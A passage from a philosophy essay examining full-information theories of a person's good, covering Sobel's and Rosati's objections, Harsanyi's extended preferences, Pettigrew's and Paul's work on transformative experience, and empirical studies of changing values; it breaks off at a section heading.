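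He does concede to his critics that nobody could fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. But he replies that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and people still compare them. This is a good reply if the judge only has to say which of two experiences felt better. It is less helpful if the judge has to decide which life to want, since the sadist's and the philanthropist's values conflict in a way that the two flavours do not.

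Campbell separates how satisfying a life would be from whether an informed person would want it. The most satisfying life open to someone, he says, might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes that most people would not want such a life even if they knew how satisfying it would be. He therefore doesn't ask the informed self what she wants. He ranks lives by "phenomenal well-being", or how well they go from the inside, which he regards as a restricted form of well-being. He also says that the ranking would exist without an informed self to discover it.

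This makes Campbell's model much less useful as a defence of full-information theories, because his informed self only measures something that is already there. A theorist who adopted the model as an account of a person's whole good would become a hedonist, someone who thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. She might have good reasons for becoming one, but she would have given up her original theory. The fifth step of the argument therefore still holds against the version of the theory that Sobel had in mind.

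*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* does without the final outlook in a different way. On its view, how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would feel about it if she never led it. It also rejects the idea that her preference between two lives determines which is better for her. So the nun's attitude to her life counts when we assess the convent, and the soldier's counts when we assess the army, whether or not an informed self looks back on either with distaste.

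This fits the case of the nun well, but it means rejecting the first step of Sobel's argument, and with it the idea that one informed judge's preferences settle the matter. The original problem of ignorance may also return. A wife who has known only contempt from her husband may feel satisfied with her marriage because she doesn't know that other marriages are different. Full-information theorists wanted to be able to say that she is missing something. That is harder to say if only the attitudes she has while leading that life count, unless the view also specifies how well informed those attitudes must be.

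### Whether the process would drive her mad

Sobel also worries that the amnesia procedure would drive the informed self insane. If it did, she would be a poor guide to the good of a sane woman. The worry is easy to believe. If she lived each of the 1,024 lives for eighty years, she would recover about 82,000 years of memories at once, including about a thousand deaths and the loss of many children who never existed in her other lives.

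The obvious reply is to stipulate that she stays sane. Full-information theorists already give her perfect reasoning, so adding good mental health seems a small step. Campbell allows something similar when he says his model may have to filter out certain cognitive defects. Defenders can also say that the objection relies too much on the limits of an ordinary mind. Railton gave her unlimited powers of thought, and a mind with such powers might hold 82,000 years of memories as easily as most people remember last week.

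A critic can answer that the stipulation may be impossible to satisfy. The theory needs an informed self who is enough like the actual woman for the informed self's preferences to bear on the woman's good. Perhaps no mind could be that much like hers and also hold all those memories without breaking down. Campbell considers the possibility that some people can't meet the conditions of his idealization. This would be awkward for a full-information theory, because a fragile person still benefits from food and friendship, however badly she would cope with remembering a thousand lives.

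Nobody knows whether the critic is right, since nobody has recovered the memory of even one extra life. Some people who survive terrible memories remain good judges of what matters to them, and others don't. Sobel's worry is only that the informed self might go mad, so it supports his conclusion less strongly than his point about the final outlook, which would apply even if she stayed sane. Tupa's view avoids the danger because an informed self who learns about lives from descriptions has no extra lives to remember.

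### How accurate the judge must be

A more general reply to Sobel is that he demands too much. His argument seems to show only that the informed self could misjudge some lives, but any judge can make mistakes. Utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most well-being, cannot predict all the consequences of their actions, and someone whose only moral principle is to keep her promises may be unsure what she promised. If the possibility of error were enough to refute an account of a person's good, it might refute every other ethical theory too.

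There is a good answer to this, which depends on the informed self's role. If her role is only to detect what is good for the person, as Railton's comparison with the physicist suggests, her occasional errors do little harm.

On other versions of the theory, the informed self's preferences make a life good or bad for the person. Suppose the informed self rejects the convent because she remembers it as a soldier would. On these versions, the convent is then bad for the woman, even though her informed self was reacting to something other than the life the woman would have there. Sobel can therefore fairly ask these theorists for a judge who has an accurate view of what the lives are like, though the judge need not be infallible about their value.

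Even so, the first step of the argument is too strong if it requires a complete and exact ranking. Two lives may be so close, or so different, that neither is better for the person. A theory that left such pairs unranked would not be defective, just as a definition of baldness can leave some heads undecided without being defective. The informed self's view of some lives could therefore be slightly imprecise without harming the theory. Sobel needs only the weaker premise that the informed self must not be badly wrong about what a life is like. The serial model often fails even this requirement. The amnesia model also fails it if the returning memories carry the final self's reactions in place of the original ones.

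### Whether such a person is possible

Loeb considers the reply that only ordinary people have these limitations, and that an idealized person need not. He answers that such a person would be psychologically impossible, because nobody could live a thousand lives or remember them all perfectly and still have a mind that worked as human minds do. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to ask what such a person would want.

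Some defenders reply that the laws of psychology, unlike the laws of logic, describe how human brains happen to work, and that the laws of physics seem to allow for many other kinds of brain. A person with a perfect memory may never exist, but philosophers and scientists often reason about things that will never exist, such as frictionless surfaces. On this view, Loeb has shown only that the informed self would be very unusual.

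The reply succeeds against the claim that the informed self is impossible in every sense, but it creates a difficulty that Velleman had already raised against Brandt in 1988, in a passage Campbell quotes. No actual person could know everything without changing psychologically, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". Different alterations might leave her with different desires. Physicists don't face this problem with a frictionless surface, because they know what to remove and how the surface would behave without it.

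Campbell answers that different informed selves would agree, whatever method produced them. This is plausible for his own model, where they only have to say which life felt better, but much less plausible if they have to say which life they want.

Suppose an engineer could enlarge a woman's memory to hold 82,000 years of experience. He would have to decide whether her griefs should fade as they do now or stay as sharp as on the day they began. If they faded, she might still want her actual self to have children. If they stayed sharp, the grief of having buried hundreds of children might make her want her actual self to have none. Both versions of her might be physically possible, but that would give him no reason to trust one version's preferences over the other's.

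## Finding a personality that can judge every life

The engineer had to decide how fast the woman's griefs would fade because her griefs affect what she wants. He would have to make similar decisions about the rest of her character, such as how devout she is and how much other people's unhappiness upsets her. Rosati argued in 1995 that no decision of this kind could be right. She thinks a judge who fully appreciated every life open to the woman would have no character of her own left from which to prefer one of them. Sobel objected that the amnesia model returns the memories to someone with the wrong outlook, but Rosati doubts that there is a right one.

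### Ice creams and characters

Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article explains the argument by contrasting two choices. In the first, someone deciding between liquorice and peach ice cream can try both. Neither flavour changes her tastes, so she can judge both by the same tastes.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness", and so deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them. If she chooses sympathy, in twenty years she will notice when a dinner guest goes quiet, and she may lie awake wondering what she said. If she chooses obtuseness, she will tell her friends what is wrong with their marriages, enjoy the evening and sleep well.

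Few people set out to become obtuse, but many take jobs that push them that way. A debt collector who was upset by every sad story, for example, would not stay in the job long.

To judge the obtuse life, the informed self has to grasp the discomfort the woman causes by freely pointing out her friends' faults. Norlin says this requires empathizing with the friends. Being told "you hurt Anna's feelings" isn't enough, since an obtuse woman can believe it and not care. But the informed self also has to know what the obtuse life is like for the woman who leads it. Much of the comfort of that life comes from not noticing Anna's reaction, so a judge who notices it loses that comfort.

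### The argument in premises

Some of Rosati's premises are psychological, so evidence about how minds work could refute them. Others are conceptual and rest on what the theory says or on what it means to prefer something. Norlin's summary suggests the following reconstruction.

1. The informed self must fully appreciate every life open to the person. (Conceptual: this is what full-information theorists require of her.)
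2. Nobody can fully appreciate certain lives without having the traits that go with them. (Psychological.)
3. Some lives open to the same person go with traits that nobody can have at the same time. (Both: it is conceptual that nobody can be attentive and oblivious to the same feelings at once, and psychological that one girl could grow up either way.)
4. The informed self must therefore take on each set of traits and give it up for the next. (This follows from the premises above.)
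5. A judge who does this has no character of her own. (Conceptual.)
6. Only a judge with a character of her own can prefer one life to another. (Conceptual.)
7. So no judge can both appreciate all the lives and prefer one of them.

Rosati wants to show that the idea of an informed self is incoherent, like the idea of a married bachelor, but the psychological premises can't support so strong a conclusion. Norlin states the second premise with the qualification "for normal people". If it holds only for them, the argument shows only that no normal person could be the informed self, and nobody had claimed that one could. Rosati needs the premise to hold for any possible mind. It comes close to that for the obtuse life, because not noticing is part of that life. It is much less clear how much of a mountaineer's daring a timid judge would have to share to judge her life.

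The fifth premise is false as stated. Suppose a drug made an actor truly spiteful for the three hours he spent playing Iago. He would take on the trait, give it up, and still have a character of his own. An informed self could likewise return to her own character after each life. But she would then lack the traits that, on the second premise, she needs to appreciate the lives fully. Rosati's defenders can therefore restate the fifth premise as the claim that no judge keeps one character while fully appreciating lives that call for different ones.

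Campbell's reply that people compare ice creams without tasting them at the same moment doesn't help here. A judge who only remembers caring about Anna's feelings may no longer care about them, just as a man can remember how much he once cared about his football team and not bother to look up the score.

The sixth premise is also too strong. Sympathetic and obtuse people both dislike pain, so a judge with only the traits they share could still rank some pairs of lives. If the obtuse life included thirty years of back pain and the sympathetic life did not, she could count the pain against the obtuse life. But she would have no basis for ranking lives that differed only in whether the woman cared about other people's feelings, and in such cases the theory has to rely on the judge's character.

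### The view from above

Rosati has an explanation for why this difficulty is easy to miss. She says full-information theorists try to lift people out of their particular, limited perspectives and give them an unlimited bird's-eye view. The idea is attractive because a bird's-eye view works well for landscapes. A walker in one valley can't see the next, but from a balloon she can see both, and the rivers run in the same places whoever is looking.

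But the woman in Rosati's example, who is choosing between a religious life and various secular ones, would have to take in the outlook she would have in each, and an outlook is a way of seeing the facts of a life rather than another fact about it. The nun she might become would see the hours of prayer as the point of the day, while the barrister she might become would see them as hours spent talking to nobody. A standpoint that included both outlooks would include both verdicts and no way to choose between them. If she ignored both verdicts, she would know only how much time a nun spends in prayer, which she could have learned without taking in either outlook.

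Some people have led both kinds of life. Edith Stein, a philosopher who had no religious belief as a young woman, became a Catholic at thirty and a Carmelite nun at forty-two. Karen Armstrong, who later wrote histories of religion, entered a convent at seventeen, left seven years later and for years afterwards wanted nothing to do with religion. Either could have claimed to know both lives. Their disagreement suggests that someone can live both lives and prefer either one, though it doesn't prove that one woman's informed self would be torn, because the two had different temperaments.

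Mill thought that one party to such a comparison is often the better judge. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that if a fool disagrees with Socrates about whose life is better, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. This has some force for the sympathetic and obtuse lives, since many sympathetic adults remember being obtuse at fourteen. But the memory usually embarrasses them, and they weren't embarrassed at the time. Mill's answer doesn't help with the religious and secular lives, because believers and unbelievers each think they are the ones who know both sides.

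Norlin does not think Rosati has shown that the informed self is impossible. He says she can only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to "vexing problems". He is right, because people have often failed to imagine things that turned out to be possible, and the crucial second premise is probably not true of every mind.

But full-information theorists need to show more than that an informed self is possible. Norlin compares their approach to the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. That account works because anyone can specify the person and the conditions (someone with normal eyesight, in daylight) and because looking at a lemon doesn't change the person's eyesight before she looks at a plum. A full-information theorist who wants a similar account of a person's good has to say what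 character the judge has after she has appreciated all the lives, and, as with the woman's griefs, more than one character may be possible.

### Understanding a trait without having it

Novelists seem to be good evidence against the second premise. Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), keeps serving his employer's guests on the night his father dies upstairs. When his employer remarks that he seems to be crying, Stevens puts it down to the strain of a hard day. To write the scene, Ishiguro had to know exactly what Stevens would fail to notice. A writer as obtuse as Stevens could not have known this, so understanding the trait seems, in this case, to require not having it.

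Still, Ishiguro invented Stevens, so nobody can check the portrait against a real man. Other people can check Robert Caro's biography of President Lyndon Johnson against letters and interviews. Caro moved to the Texas Hill Country for about three years because he thought he couldn't understand Johnson without knowing the place Johnson came from. He didn't need to want power as Johnson did to describe what Johnson would do to get it.

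These cases show that people can often work out what someone with a trait they lack would notice, feel and do. Rosati's argument depends on whether that amounts to fully appreciating the person's life. Stevens looks back on the evening of his father's death with a sense of triumph. A good reader understands this but feels something closer to pity. She appreciates his life if that means knowing that he feels triumph, and how strongly, but not if it means seeing the evening as a triumph, which she couldn't do while she pitied him.

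Full-information theorists have good reason to prefer the weaker requirement, because it lets the judge keep one character throughout, and the incoherence argument then fails. But the judge's preferences would depend on that character as well as on her information. A reader who admired self-command above everything might envy Stevens without misunderstanding him. The theorist would then have to say which character the judge should have, and why.

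The obvious choice is the actual woman's current character, which is at least her own. Rosati objects that this would identify a person with her current motivations. She may have ideals that conflict with them, so she would have no proper way to ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are part of her motivations. A blunt woman who admires her gentle aunt, and sometimes wishes she were more like her, already has something in her character that favours the sympathetic life.

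Beaulieu's reply gives the judge a way to choose between characters without having each of them. It helps less when the woman has no ideal that bears on the choice, or has two that conflict. She may admire her aunt's gentleness and her grandmother's refusal to care what anyone thought. Knowing what each life would be like wouldn't tell her whether to be more like her aunt or her grandmother.

### Imagining oneself as somebody else

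Economists have a similar problem when they compare the welfare of different people. Suppose that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. As Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Emily's preferences then give one ranking of states of affairs and Faruk's give another, and it isn't obvious how the two rankings could show that Emily is better off than Faruk.

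The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution, beginning in 1953, that relies on what he called "imaginative empathy". Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, sets it out with a spectator, Raj, who compares Phil's life in one outcome, x, with Jim's life in another outcome, y. Raj imagines having Phil's circumstances and Phil's tastes, and then having Jim's. If A stands for a person's circumstances and other attributes, and R for his tastes, Raj is comparing two bundles:

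(A of Phil in x, R of Phil) and (A of Jim in y, R of Jim)

If a spectator would rather have Phil's bundle than Jim's, he has an *extended preference* for Phil's life in x over Jim's life in y. Harsanyi assumed that all spectators would have the same extended preferences, so their shared ranking would show who was better off.

Rosati's question arises here too. The bundles already include Phil's and Jim's tastes, so it is unclear whose tastes Raj uses to compare them. If he uses his own love of quiet, he may favour Phil's quiet life, while a spectator who loved parties might favour Jim's. Harsanyi's assumption that all spectators agree would solve this problem and Rosati's. If everyone who set her own traits aside would rank lives in the same way, a judge could rank them without a character of her own. But Greaves and Lederman argue that the assumption is false, at least on the usual, fairly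 undemanding accounts of being informed and rational.

Adler also raises what he calls the *essential attribute problem*. Phil may have attributes that Raj couldn't acquire without ceasing to be Raj. For example, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had different parents. If Kripke is right, and Phil's parentage affects how well Phil's life goes, Raj can't fully put himself in Phil's place. Adler notes that Harsanyi stipulated that the attributes being compared must be ones that each person could have. This avoids the problem only by leaving out any essential attributes that affect people's welfare.

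Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy, an attitude of care and concern. Raj doesn't have to imagine being Phil if he can care about Phil and ask what would be good for him, as a talkative father can want a quiet evening for his shy son. This seems a sensible way to think about other people, but it is less useful for defining a person's good by what an informed judge would want, because Adler's spectators rely partly on their own judgements about well-being. A full-information theorist who borrowed the idea would be using judgements about what is good for people to explain what it is for something to be good for them.

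Greaves and Lederman are less worried about whether extended preferences make sense. In their example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Suppose Makena would rather be herself eating meat than be Laurence, with his preferences, eating fish. If she is comparing her own dinner with a situation in which she is identical to Laurence, that situation is impossible, as Adler had pointed out. Yet people readily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. John can't act on that preference, but a sick man can still prefer to be well when there is no cure.

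They nevertheless advise anyone who explains welfare by preferences to give up extended preferences as the basis for comparing people. They argue that the resulting ranking will either fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives or leave a great many comparisons unsettled. Avoiding both results requires accepting an unattractive holism, in which facts about what is better have no firm grounding in preferences.

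The two results a theorist would be trying to avoid have close counterparts for one woman with several possible lives. If she would prefer the convent as a nun and the army as a soldier, ranking either life first goes against what she would prefer while leading the other. If the theorist refuses to go against either preference, he will have to leave the two lives unranked.

### Two senses of "a different person"

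After thirty years in a convent, a woman may say that she is a different person from the girl who entered. She means that her character has changed, not that somebody else has taken the girl's place. Philosophers would say that she is *numerically* the same person as the girl, because there is only one woman, but *qualitatively* different. The same is true across possible lives. The nun and the soldier might share no opinions or habits at fifty, but the same eighteen-year-old could have become either, so they are numerically the same person.

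It is not obvious that the informed self would be a numerically different person, because that depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Some philosophers think that a person is a living human organism, so she would still be herself as long as the organism survived, whatever she remembered. Others follow John Locke, who thought that a person continues through consciousness of her past. The informed self would remember being the girl, which counts in favour of their being the same person, although the girl's eighteen years would be a very small part of what she remembered. Many of Locke's successors also think a person can survive any amount of change if it happens gradually enough, and Railton proposed to reach the informed self by small steps.

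If the fully informed woman were somebody else, the theory would face a problem like Adler's. It defines the woman's good by what she would want if she were fully informed, but she could not possibly be fully informed, just as Makena could not possibly be Laurence.

Rosati's incoherence argument doesn't depend on whether the informed self is numerically the same woman. Even if she is, she would have to take on both the sympathetic traits and the obtuse ones, and she would need a character from which to prefer one life to the other. A stranger judging the lives in her place would have the same difficulty.

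Rosati needs the claim that no single character would allow a judge to fully appreciate every life. It isn't enough that the informed self's character would differ from the actual woman's, since people whose characters have changed can still prefer one thing to another. A retired soldier may prefer gardening to everything he wanted as a recruit. If the stronger claim is false, the informed self is coherent, but she may still care about very different things from the woman whose good she is supposed to determine.

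## Telling corrected beliefs from changed values

An informed self might want something different from the woman she judges for because she has learned what an option is really like, as Lonnie would if a doctor told him about milk. This is *corrective information*, which changes a preference only by changing beliefs about the options. Acquiring *transforming information* changes what a person cares about, so it might give the informed self a concern that the woman never had. Sobel trusts informed desires because they are desires for the option as it really is. That is a good reason to trust corrective information but a weaker reason to trust transforming information, because a woman's view of an option can be equally accurate before and after she acquires a new concern.

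### Gin, petrol and water

Decision theorists represent a preference with two ingredients, how likely the person thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. An option's *expected value* is the total of these, outcome by outcome:

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. Suppose a woman at a party thinks a glass is 95 per cent likely to hold gin, which she values at 10, and 5 per cent likely to hold petrol, which she values at −100. The expected value of drinking it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. Water is worth 2 to her, so she prefers the doubtful glass. Then she learns that it is petrol. The expected value of drinking it is now −100, so she takes the water. The information changed her belief about the glass but not how much she valued gin, water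 or petrol.

By her own standards she should welcome this information. If she could find out for nothing what was in the glass before choosing, she would have a 95 per cent chance of drinking gin and a 5 per cent chance of drinking water. That is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, more than twice what she expects from drinking without asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. This gives an actual self an excellent reason to defer to a better-informed one, but the proof assumes that her values stay the same while she looks.

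The model works only if the outcomes are fully described. If the woman had put a single value on "drinking what is in the glass", that value would have fallen from 4.5 to −100 after the news, and she would seem to have changed her values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, requires the value of a loosely described outcome to be the probability-weighted average of the values of the detailed outcomes it covers. Marriage and a career in medicine are loosely described outcomes, so someone who says she no longer values marriage may only have learned what marriage would involve for her.

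A person's choices don't show whether her beliefs or her values have changed, either. The woman would also have refused the glass if she still thought it was probably gin but had come to like gin less, so that gin was worth only 7 to her (0.95 × 7 − 5 = 1.65).

### Whether tasting reveals a value or creates one

Sobel's pineapple example looks like another case of corrective information. A woman who has never tasted pineapple might value a delicious fruit at 9 and a dull one at 1, and think there is one chance in five that pineapple is delicious. Its expected value is then 2.6, so she eats an apple, which she values at 4. After one bite of pineapple, she knows it is delicious and values it at 9. If this is what happened, she valued delicious fruit all along, and the bite only corrected her belief about whether pineapple was delicious.

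Someone trying durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, may have had no attitude to its flavour until she tasted it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such a person as learning both what durian is like and how she values it, which suggests that the value was already there. But the first bite could have created her liking, just as a first meeting can create a dislike between two people, and it would feel the same to her either way.

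For pineapple, it hardly matters whether tasting it revealed a liking or produced one, because the woman already cares about pleasant tastes. Pettigrew tells a story about his brother, who hated broccoli and did not want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. The joke works because all he has against broccoli is the taste, which would no longer be a problem if he learned to like it. Either way, learning to like it would give him more of something he wants now. The difference between revealing and producing a liking would matter if the liking served nothing he already wanted.

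### The woman who came to prefer the city

Suppose a woman rates life in her village 7 and life in the city 4. Her employer sends her to the city for ten years, and at the end she rates the village 3 and the city 8. She had studied in the city before the move, and she correctly predicted the rent, the noise and how seldom she would see her sister. But she used to like knowing everybody she met, and now she likes not knowing them. Her values changed while her beliefs stayed the same, the reverse of the petrol case. Expected value favours the village on her old ratings and the city on her new ones, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

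Perhaps her values did not change, and she always valued living in a way that suited her, which meant the village at thirty and the city at forty. Pettigrew considers a general theory like this, in which each moment of a life counts for as much as the person values it at that moment. He thinks the theory is right about tastes, such as those in ice cream, but makes it too easy to justify changing oneself. If a drastic change would bring a person more of what she would then want, the theory requires her to make it, however little she wants it now. He asks what it would mean to value something if one would happily stop valuing it whenever other values would be better satisfied.

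The woman also differs from Pettigrew's brother in that his liking for pleasant tastes explains what he orders in a restaurant today, while "living in a way that suits her" doesn't explain why she preferred the village at thirty. It is just a name for whatever she prefers. If a description like this were enough to show that her values hadn't changed, nobody's values could change, and the distinction between corrective and transforming information would disappear.

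Carel and Kidd (2019) point out in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually. The woman's rating of the city could have risen from 4 to 8 in forty steps of 0.1, each too small for her to notice. This raises a difficulty for Railton's proposal to reach the informed self by small steps, because each step may leave most of her concerns unchanged even though all forty together do not.

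### Whether learning changes only beliefs

If desires can't be true or false, as Humeans hold, nothing a person learns could show that her basic desires, the ones that don't depend on other desires, are false. A Humean might go further and claim that learning changes only beliefs. On this view, learning changes a preference only by connecting an option with something the person already wanted or wanted to avoid, as news of the petrol did. If the woman's basic desires changed in the city, the cause was habit, new friends or ten years of getting older rather than anything she learned. An informed self who only learned things would therefore keep the actual self's basic desires.

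This explains many apparent changes of heart well. A man who loses interest in a house when he hears about the damp has the same desires he had before. But the Humean claim is about what learning can cause, and it does not follow from the claim that desires can't be true or false. Hume himself thought that a lively idea of something good or bad stirs the passions more than a faint one, and Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would be pointless if facts had no such effects.

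Pettigrew gives an example in which the same evidence changes both his beliefs and his values. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He thinks she is as likely to be an introvert as an extrovert, and he assigns a value of 2 to being her parent either way and 1 to not adopting. Five years later he thinks it 75 per cent likely that she is an introvert, and he values being the parent of an introvert at 6 and of an extrovert at −10. Getting to know a child who seems quiet has made him want a quiet child, though he has not discovered any fact about introverts that makes them better to bring up.

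The expected value of being Sophie's parent is still 2, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2. If his friends asked him only whether he was glad to have adopted her, they would conclude that nothing had changed. A preference can therefore stay the same while the beliefs and values behind it both change.

A Humean can treat this as a side effect and remove it by stipulating that the informed self learns everything about Sophie while her concerns stay fixed. This makes sense for facts about rent or petrol. But some philosophers think that caring about certain goods is part of understanding them. John McDowell, for example, argued that a kind person sees a friend's distress in a way that nobody could fully share without being moved to help. In a simpler case, someone who can explain exactly how a joke works, but has never found it or anything like it funny, seems to be missing what the people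 laughing have grasped. If some goods are like this, fixing the informed self's concerns would also prevent her from learning about them.

The strongest evidence against this claim comes from people who have stopped caring. A severely depressed man may know just what his daughter's company used to mean to him and feel nothing when she visits. It would be odd to say he had forgotten a fact. But he knows what her company is worth because he once enjoyed it, so his case is consistent with a weaker claim, that a person must care about some goods at some time to understand them. The weaker claim still causes trouble for full-information theories, because the informed self has to understand lives built around things the actual self has never cared about, and would have to start caring about them to do so.

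### Knowing a craving from the inside

Addiction is the clearest case in which knowing what something is like includes wanting it. A woman who has never smoked can learn from reports that smokers often want a cigarette within minutes of waking. This is corrective information, and she will probably count it against smoking. But she could know what the craving is like only by having it, and while she had it she would want a cigarette. The fact that smoking creates a powerful desire for cigarettes would therefore make her less inclined to smoke if she learned it from reports, but more inclined if she learned it by experience.

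A full-information theorist could ask her to experience the craving, let it pass and then judge, but people seem to lose some of the knowledge along with the craving. In *Altered States*, Gary Badger and colleagues (2007) asked a small group of people in treatment for heroin addiction how much they valued an extra dose of their medication. They valued it more when they were craving than when they had just had a dose, even if they would not receive the extra dose for several days. Despite years of experience of craving, they judged a future craving differently depending on whether they had one at the time.

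Railton's theory handles the craving better, as it did the alcoholic's, because the informed self can want the actual self to be free of it. To do so, she must treat the craving as a fact about smokers and give it no authority over her judgement. That seems right for nicotine. But the soldier's taste for danger and the nun's love of prayer are also desires acquired by living a certain life, and it is much less obvious that the informed self should treat those the same way. If she gives authority to the love of prayer but not to the craving, she must be relying on something other than information, since she is equally well informed about both.

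### Transformative experiences

L. A. Paul's distinction between two kinds of transformation helps to explain why the pineapple and city examples differ. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could only have learned by having an experience of that kind. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view, for instance by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of durian is epistemically transformative but usually doesn't change a person's character. Ten years in a city she already knew may be personally transformative while teaching her little.

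In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that having a first child is usually both epistemically and personally transformative. Prospective parents often decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them. Paul thinks this method cannot give a rational choice because, like Mary in her black-and-white room, they can't know what the new experience will be like, so they can't know how much they will value it. The epistemic transformation therefore leaves them without a value to use in an expected-value calculation. The personal transformation creates the opposite problem, since it gives them two values, one from before the child and one from after, and no basis for choosing between them.

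Many philosophers think people can learn more about a transformative experience beforehand than Paul supposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies. Elizabeth Harman says that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul answers that for such a person the birth may not be transformative, because the transformation has already happened. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that delights everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe what they saw. It would be sensible to look. Paul accepts that such a choice can be reasonable but says the person isn't basing it on what the experience will be like for her, which is how people are supposed to choose whether to have children.

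These replies help a full-information theorist less than they help a prospective parent. The theorist doesn't have to say that anyone can know in advance what is good for her. He can agree that the actual self can't assign a value to having a child and say that the informed self, who has had one, can. His real difficulty is that having a child may be worth one thing by her old values and another by her new ones. The testimony of other parents doesn't remove this difficulty. If every parent reported that her values had changed and that she was glad, a childless woman would know how her own values were going to change and still have to decide whether that change counted in favour of having a child.

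### Averaging the values of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after spending years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He describes himself as an aggregate of selves with different values, and he chooses as one would for a group. For each way his life might go, he averages the values he would have at each time in that life, using weights that add up to 1. He then chooses the option with the highest expected value on those averages.

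He averages only values and keeps his present beliefs. He explains that when someone decides for a group, nobody can complain if she relies on her own beliefs, as long as she has taken the others' into account as evidence, because beliefs all aim at the truth. The others could complain if she relied only on her own values. This seems to me the clearest statement of why corrective and transforming information deserve different treatment. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false and evidence can show which, but a woman's values at thirty can conflict with her values at forty without either being a mistake.

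If the woman from the village stays, her values will not change, so the village is worth 7 to her both now and later. If she moves, the city is worth 4 by her present values and 8 by her later ones. Under the rule, with half the weight on each set of values, moving is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so she should stay. If her present values have weight *w*, moving is worth 8 − 4*w*, which is more than 7 only if *w* is less than a quarter.

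Her later values therefore count, but they don't automatically decide the choice, as they would if she deferred to her future self. Setting *w* is difficult, and no fact about the city or the village determines it. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set the weights. He also concedes that the rule can rank options differently depending on how finely one describes the outcomes, and suggests that one level of description must be right.

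Paul made two objections in 2022, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The first is that Pettigrew's rule treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, but the question was how she can choose as one person. The second is that the rule assumes she can compare the strength of her values at different times. The calculation above counted an 8 at forty as one point better than a 7 at thirty. But a woman who has become harder to please might use 8 for what she would once have called 10. With equal weights, that would raise the value of moving to 7, the same as staying.

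### Evidence that values change

How serious the problem is for actual people depends on how much their values change and whether they expect the change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. They then randomly assigned each person either to rate the values as they would have ten years earlier or to predict how they would rate them in ten years. They compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life.

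Predictors expected less change than the older reporters remembered. In the regression, which coded predictors as 1 and reporters as −1, the coefficient was −0.46 (p < 0.001). The gap was smaller among older participants but persisted among those over fifty. In a separate experiment with 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week.

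The comparison of values relies on people's memories of what they used to care about. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the result would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two tests correlated at 0.52, while the current and remembered personalities of Quoidbach's own participants correlated at 0.51. Current and predicted personality correlated at 0.65, and a higher correlation means less change. People therefore seem to remember changes in their personality fairly accurately and to underestimate future ones. There was no matching check for values, so the gap between remembered and predicted change in values may be partly due to faulty memory.

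Even if the result for values is right, it doesn't show that information changes values, because ten years bring children, illnesses and new jobs as well as information. It does undermine one easy reply to the critics, that an informed self would probably care about much the same things because people's values are fairly stable. People tend to believe this about themselves, and they seem to be wrong. They may make the opposite mistake about how they will feel. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen notes studies suggesting that people considerably overestimate how much their choices will affect how pleasant their lives feel. A person might thus expect parenthood to change her happiness more than it will and her values less.

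Health economists have long compared how patients and the public rate the same conditions, often on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. In a comparison by David Sackett and George Torrance (1978), members of the public rated life on dialysis at about 0.39, while patients on dialysis rated it at about 0.56. Ten years on dialysis are therefore worth about four years in full health by the public's rating and between five and six by the patients' rating.

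The patients may know more than healthy people do. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to report their moods over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. The healthy people therefore had a false belief about mood on dialysis, which experience would have corrected.

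A corrected belief should survive the end of the experience that corrected it. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They may have forgotten what it was like, as the title suggests, or current patients may value their lives by standards that they give up when they recover. Both groups have experienced life with a colostomy, so a theorist who wanted to consult an informed self about it would still have to choose between them.

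### Tests for a change of values

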